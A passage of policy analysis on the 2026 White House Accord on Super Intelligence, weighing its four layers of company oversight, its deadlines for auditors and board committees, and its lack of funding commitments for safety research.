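On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

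None of these terms sets an amount of safety research, and the Accord provides no money for it. Participants can share results and methods at the meetings, but the meetings don't stop anyone from cutting back on research as the stock of knowledge grows. The audits could raise safety effort inside each company, although Gan's model suggests that faster racing would cancel part of the benefit.

The usual criticism is that the Accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". Defenders can reply that the text leaves room for later laws and that the companies have since accepted deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are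 to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

Voluntary meetings may still help with safeguards, where overall safety depends on the developer that does least. Developers can use them to agree on a higher common standard, and credible audits can give each developer confidence that the others meet it. Meetings may help less with research, because a developer can benefit from the others' findings without matching their effort. The signatories could use the meetings to commit to multi-year research budgets and ask their new auditors to check that they spend the money.
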